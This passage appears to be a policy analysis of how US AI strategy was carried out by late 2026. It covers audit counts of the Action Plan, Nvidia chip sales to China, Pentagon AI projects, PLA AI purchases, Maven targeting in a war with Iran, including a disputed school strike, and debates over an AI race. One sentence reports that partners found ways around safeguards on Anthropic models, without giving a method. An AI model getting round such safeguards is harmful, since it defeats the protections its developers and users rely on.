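The fullest public audit is the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which covers the period to 27 August 2026. It divides the plan into 103 recommendations, while GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* refers to more than 90 actions. By the Wilson Center's count, agencies had completed seven recommendations, partly carried out 54 and begun work on nine. It could not verify progress on the other 33, though some of that work may be secret. The audit therefore confirmed some action on about two-thirds of the recommendations, but completion of only 7 per cent.

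In those seven cases, agencies completed "a public administrative output", which may not have changed anything outside the government. Departments have the strongest record on recommendations they could satisfy by producing a document. For example, Commerce's testing centre has published evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, and worked with its British counterpart on a preliminary assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The public record doesn't yet show agencies using the results to decide what to buy or block.

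Federal agencies have also committed money to some recommendations. The National Science Foundation had offered up to $100 million for a network of remotely operated laboratories by the January hearing, and the programme had grown to $400 million by August. The Labor Department announced about $50 million in grants for rapid retraining. That is a small sum if AI puts many people out of work, but more than the plan had promised.

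Construction is further behind. The Energy Department has chosen four federal sites for data centres, and at one of them, in South Carolina, a contractor is negotiating a lease. The Wilson Center found no completed data centre and no additional electricity that it could attribute to the plan. Thirteen months is a short time to build either, so this is weak evidence of neglect.

The gaps in biosecurity are harder to excuse because closing them mostly takes rules, which a government can write quickly. Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly supply someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus. Trump's advisers recommended enforcing customer checks more strictly and creating a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious buyers. The Wilson Center found neither in place, although a weaker framework from 2024 still applies to federally funded research.

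The audit's evidence on national security is also weaker than it looks. It consists mainly of the testing centre's evaluations and two presidential memoranda. One of the memoranda, NSPM-11, is a list of orders, so the audit is partly counting one promise as evidence that another was kept.

Stanford HAI, a university institute, checked progress on Biden's Executive Order 14110 after 90 days. The White House said it had met every requirement due by then, but the institute could confirm only about half of them. The UK government also assessed its own progress on the British plan, so its total deserves the same caution.

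| Text | Who counted | After how long | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Stanford HAI | 90 days | of 21 requirements due, 11 done, 8 in progress, 2 unconfirmed |
| Action Plan | Wilson Center | 13 months | of 103 recommendations, 7 done, 54 partly done, 9 in progress, 33 unverifiable |
| British action plan | UK government | 1 year | 38 of 50 commitments met |

Biden's order did far better than Trump's plan on completed tasks, probably in part because it was binding and had deadlines. But Biden's staff chose the early tasks knowing that agencies had only 90 days, and many of the plan's recommendations would take years under any president.

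### Selling Nvidia's chips to China

Trump's decisions about Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, only partly follow the Action Plan's advice to deny adversaries advanced computing power.

In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip that the company had designed to stay within Biden's limits. It reversed the decision in July, about a week before the Action Plan came out. In August Trump confirmed that the government would take 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from those sales. On 8 December he announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, with the government taking 25 per cent. An H200 scores more than six times as high as an H20 on the performance measure in American export rules.

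The Justice Department announced on the same day that it had broken up a network that had smuggled or tried to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips to China. A federal prosecutor said that whoever controlled such chips would control AI and the future. The president was about to allow licensed sales of the H200 to China.

When the Commerce Department moved the H200 to case-by-case review in January 2026, it required testing in the United States and limited shipments to China to half the volume sold to American customers.

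Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, gave an argument for selling in July 2025, when he said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Software written for Nvidia's chips is hard to move to those of Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, so sales to China might deprive Huawei of customers and experience. But Chinese laboratories can also use the chips to train better models straight away. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. If he was right, sales relieve the shortage that was holding his company back.

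China's government seems to have understood the risk of dependence. Its regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security flaws in the H20 chip, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Lutnick's plan cannot work if the Chinese government keeps companies from buying the chips.

The Wilson Center writes that Trump has yet to make major revisions to Biden's controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. This understates the change for the H200, because buyers who could expect a refusal in 2025 could expect to have their applications considered in 2026. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again by restricting Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres. The government has followed the plan's advice on closing loopholes more closely than it has pursued the aim behind that advice.

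Trump's government also withheld AI from allies, although the Action Plan had offered them the whole American AI stack. In June 2026 the government temporarily restricted access by people outside the United States to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, after some of the company's partners reported ways around the models' safeguards. Nobody could have predicted from the plan that, for a time, a Chinese company could apply for H200 chips while a British one could lose access to one of the most capable American models.

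### Seven projects and eleven tasks

Hegseth gave his seven Pace-Setting Projects until 9 July 2026 to demonstrate something with their intended users. Two clearly did, two probably did, and there is no public evidence either way for the remaining three.

| Project | Public evidence | Deadline met? |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | more than 1.2 million users by spring 2026 | yes |
| Swarm Forge | live drone attack on dummy tanks, 8 January | yes, though perhaps without AI |
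| Agent Network | launch with three regional commands in June | probably |
| Enterprise Agents | tens of thousands of agents in use, but no published playbook | probably |
| Ender's Foundry | work with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA | unknown |
| Open Arsenal | a hackathon in June | unknown |
| Project Grant | the Pacific command is a co-leader | unknown |

Swarm Forge met its deadline with a test held the day before the date on Hegseth's strategy, which set that deadline. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm on American soil* (2026) describes the test, which took place in Florida on 8 January. A single operator commanded four small drones, some carrying explosives. One drone led the other three towards a column of inflatable tanks, which blew up almost simultaneously. A defence official did not specify whether or how the drones had used AI.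 The Pentagon may have given an existing experiment the new project's name.

A second, larger event was planned for June. The Pentagon chose 25 companies to take part, including Anduril and Lockheed Martin, according to *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026). The event's results don't appear to be public.

The best evidence on the other projects comes from what Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House subcommittee in May. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), he said that GenAI.mil had put over 60,000 AI agents to work and trained more than 30,000 people, or about one user in 40. According to Potomac Officers Club, an unnamed official had said that staff created over 100,000 agents in five weeks. Both figures could be right if staff abandoned many of the agents they created.

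Stanley also gave a small clue about Project Grant, the mysterious deterrence project. The Pacific command co-leads it, which would suit a project for deterring China. It also combines data that separate laws on military operations and intelligence have kept apart.

His statement calls for some caution because he was asking Congress for money. He wrote, for example, that the department owned 640 million acres on which it could build energy and AI projects. That is roughly all the land the federal government owns, and most of it belongs to other departments.

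The Pentagon has bought AI quickly. Stanley reported that his office could award some flexible contracts in as little as 45 days, down from years. By early June, eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, had agreed to put AI on the military's classified networks, according to CDO Magazine's *War Department Partners With Leading AI Firms to Expand Military AI Capabilities* (2026). In September, Quiroz-Gutierrez's *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was extending both models to its whole workforce.

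These purchases fit Trump's order in NSPM-11 to get the newest models from several vendors, but they can't show that the order led to them. The agreements with the eight companies became public at almost the same time as the memorandum, and negotiations must have started well before it.

The documents that NSPM-11 required in its eleven dated tasks are much harder to find. By early December there was no public sign of the new Directive 3000.09, the governance policy or the computing roadmap, all due in September. According to the White House text, this is partly because one product is a classified annex and two of the documents due in October had to go to the president's advisers for review before publication. Public sources therefore don't show how many of the deadlines the agencies met.

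On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the Pentagon's drone operations together, as Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops*. The Pentagon's January strategy did not mention this command. A reader of the strategy would have expected more drones, but probably not a new command within the year.

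Renaming makes these efforts harder to follow. A notice in Soldier Systems Daily (2026) suggests that Stanley's office had become the "Super Intelligence Office" by the autumn, and says that existing programmes will continue under the new name.

### What China's army has been buying

China's documents set no public deadlines for military AI, so researchers have studied purchases by its armed forces, the PLA. PLA units and their suppliers publish many of their requests for bids and the names of the winners. Researchers can collect the notices that involve AI and sort them by purpose and supplier.

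Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy examined 343 AI-related contracts from 2020 for CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021). They found that the PLA was buying AI mainly for intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition in unmanned vehicles. They estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, similar to their estimate for the American armed forces.

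Unmanned vehicles were therefore already a priority in 2020, two years before Xi Jinping told the armed forces to speed up work on them. His order probably confirmed a direction the PLA had taken. Predictive maintenance, which means repairing a part just before it fails, helps keep aircraft flying but doesn't appear among the military uses in the 2017 plan.

A larger CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), used 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou found that 1,560 organisations had won at least one contract and 338 had won two or more. The biggest winners were state-owned arms companies and research institutes with long ties to the military. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 repeat winners were outside this group, and about two-thirds of those were founded in 2010 or later.

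This suggests that China's policy of military-civil fusion is working better than its officials' complaints imply. The PLA has evidently found ways to buy from young companies despite the certificates and procedures that are supposed to keep them out. How much it depends on them is less clear, because nearly four-fifths of all the winners won only one contract, and a company that sold the army a single translation program adds little to its military strength.

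The PLA has also sought the kind of general-purpose model that the Pentagon offers on GenAI.mil. In October 2025, Reuters reported seeing about a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. Chinese leaders had not presented such models as a route to military strength, so the tenders show an interest missing from their strategies.

Procurement notices have serious limits as evidence. The most sensitive contracts are secret and likely differ from the public ones. A unit may call ordinary software "intelligent" to please its superiors, just as Pentagon offices have reason to relabel their work. A contract also proves only that the army paid for something, and armies everywhere own equipment they don't use. The notices are still better evidence than officers' articles about future war, because a buyer has to commit money.

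### Maven in the war with Iran

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the best test so far of what the United States does with military AI. The main system was Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts who were spending up to 16 hours a day watching drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts.

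Maven's models search images and video for objects that might matter and alert an analyst. The system also brings in intercepted signals and other data, so staff who once switched between eight screens can work from one. Commanders and staff then use the same display to choose and plan strikes.

Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data system had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks. The number of users had quadrupled to more than 50,000. The armed forces clearly used Maven on a huge scale, but "enabled" could mean that a model found a target nobody knew about, or that officers used the software to schedule a strike they had planned years before.

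His claims about speed are also hard to interpret. In one paragraph he says the systems cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and in another that the time needed to coordinate targets in the region fell from weeks to hours. He may have meant different steps in the process. Neither figure measures how long a person spent checking each target, which a reader would need to know to judge whether human control was real.

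The most serious dispute concerns a school in the Iranian city of Minab, where a strike killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

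These explanations may overlap. If an old database listed the building as a military site, Maven could have simply displayed the error, and Palantir could truthfully say that its software worked. A slower process might have given somebody time to notice the playground. But people have also bombed the wrong buildings from old maps without AI, as when American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The Pentagon could narrow the dispute by publishing the age of the data and the time its staff spent on the target.

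Maven also reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude during the war, although Trump had ordered the government the day before the fighting began to stop using the company's technology. The order allowed time for a phase-out, so this use may not have violated it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web.

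The war closely matches Hegseth's promise of speed. In January he wrote about using AI for everything up to "kill chain execution", and within two months the forces had done so thousands of times. However, Project Maven is much older than his strategy. Stanley describes the strategy as codifying Maven's lessons, so in this case the practice shaped the text.

There is less evidence that the government is keeping Trump's promise in NSPM-11 of operations precise enough to spare civilians. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute critical of the administration, says the Pentagon has sharply cut back its assessment of risks to civilians and its weapons testing. AI might still have made the average strike more accurate, but without those assessments the Pentagon will find that difficult to show.

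Stanley reports that Iran also used drones and missiles to attack commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had argued that states might strike data centres to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence. Iran was retaliating in an ordinary war, but its attacks show how exposed such buildings are. The United States still agreed to its large chip deal with nearby Qatar nine months after the war began.

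### Does talk of a race create one?

Some researchers think the language in these strategies affects conduct more than the listed tasks do. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, argued that talking about a race is dangerous even if no race exists, because it encourages people to see safety work as a delay and foreign researchers as enemies. They added that a real race would also tempt people to cut corners, and that somebody winning it could be dangerous.

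In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China's government was racing the United States towards AGI or superintelligence for a decisive advantage. Its policies put more weight on applying AI in the economy. In his view, Americans who wanted less regulation or tighter controls on China had promoted the story of a two-country race, and it could become self-fulfilling.

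The danger would develop in stages. American officials say that China is racing, and they restrict its access to chips. Chinese officials conclude that the United States wants to hold their country back, so they put more money into their own chips and models. The Americans then cite that spending as proof that they were right.

In the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States had the lead, but Kennedy's government still deployed hundreds of new missiles. The Soviet Union then spent much of the decade catching up.

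Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already made the opposing case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that China would make an enormous effort to get it once its leaders understood this. On that view, the technology creates the race, and polite language in Washington would only help China catch up unnoticed.

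The Chinese record partly supports each side. The State Council set its goal for 2030 in 2017, before the American chip controls and any of the five American texts, so American talk of "dominance" cannot have started the competition. But the plan aimed to build an industry and a research base, and Kyle Chan testified in 2026 that the government was still more interested in using AI than in reaching AGI. Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, but China's current plans are poor evidence for it, because China could do well in the competition they describe without anyone reaching superintelligence.

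Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is stronger as a warning about what rivals may conclude than as an account of how Washington makes decisions. Trump's officials cited the race to justify denying China advanced chips, and later to justify letting American companies sell it some. Knowing who expects to profit from a sale would help more in predicting their next decision on chips than knowing what they say about the race.
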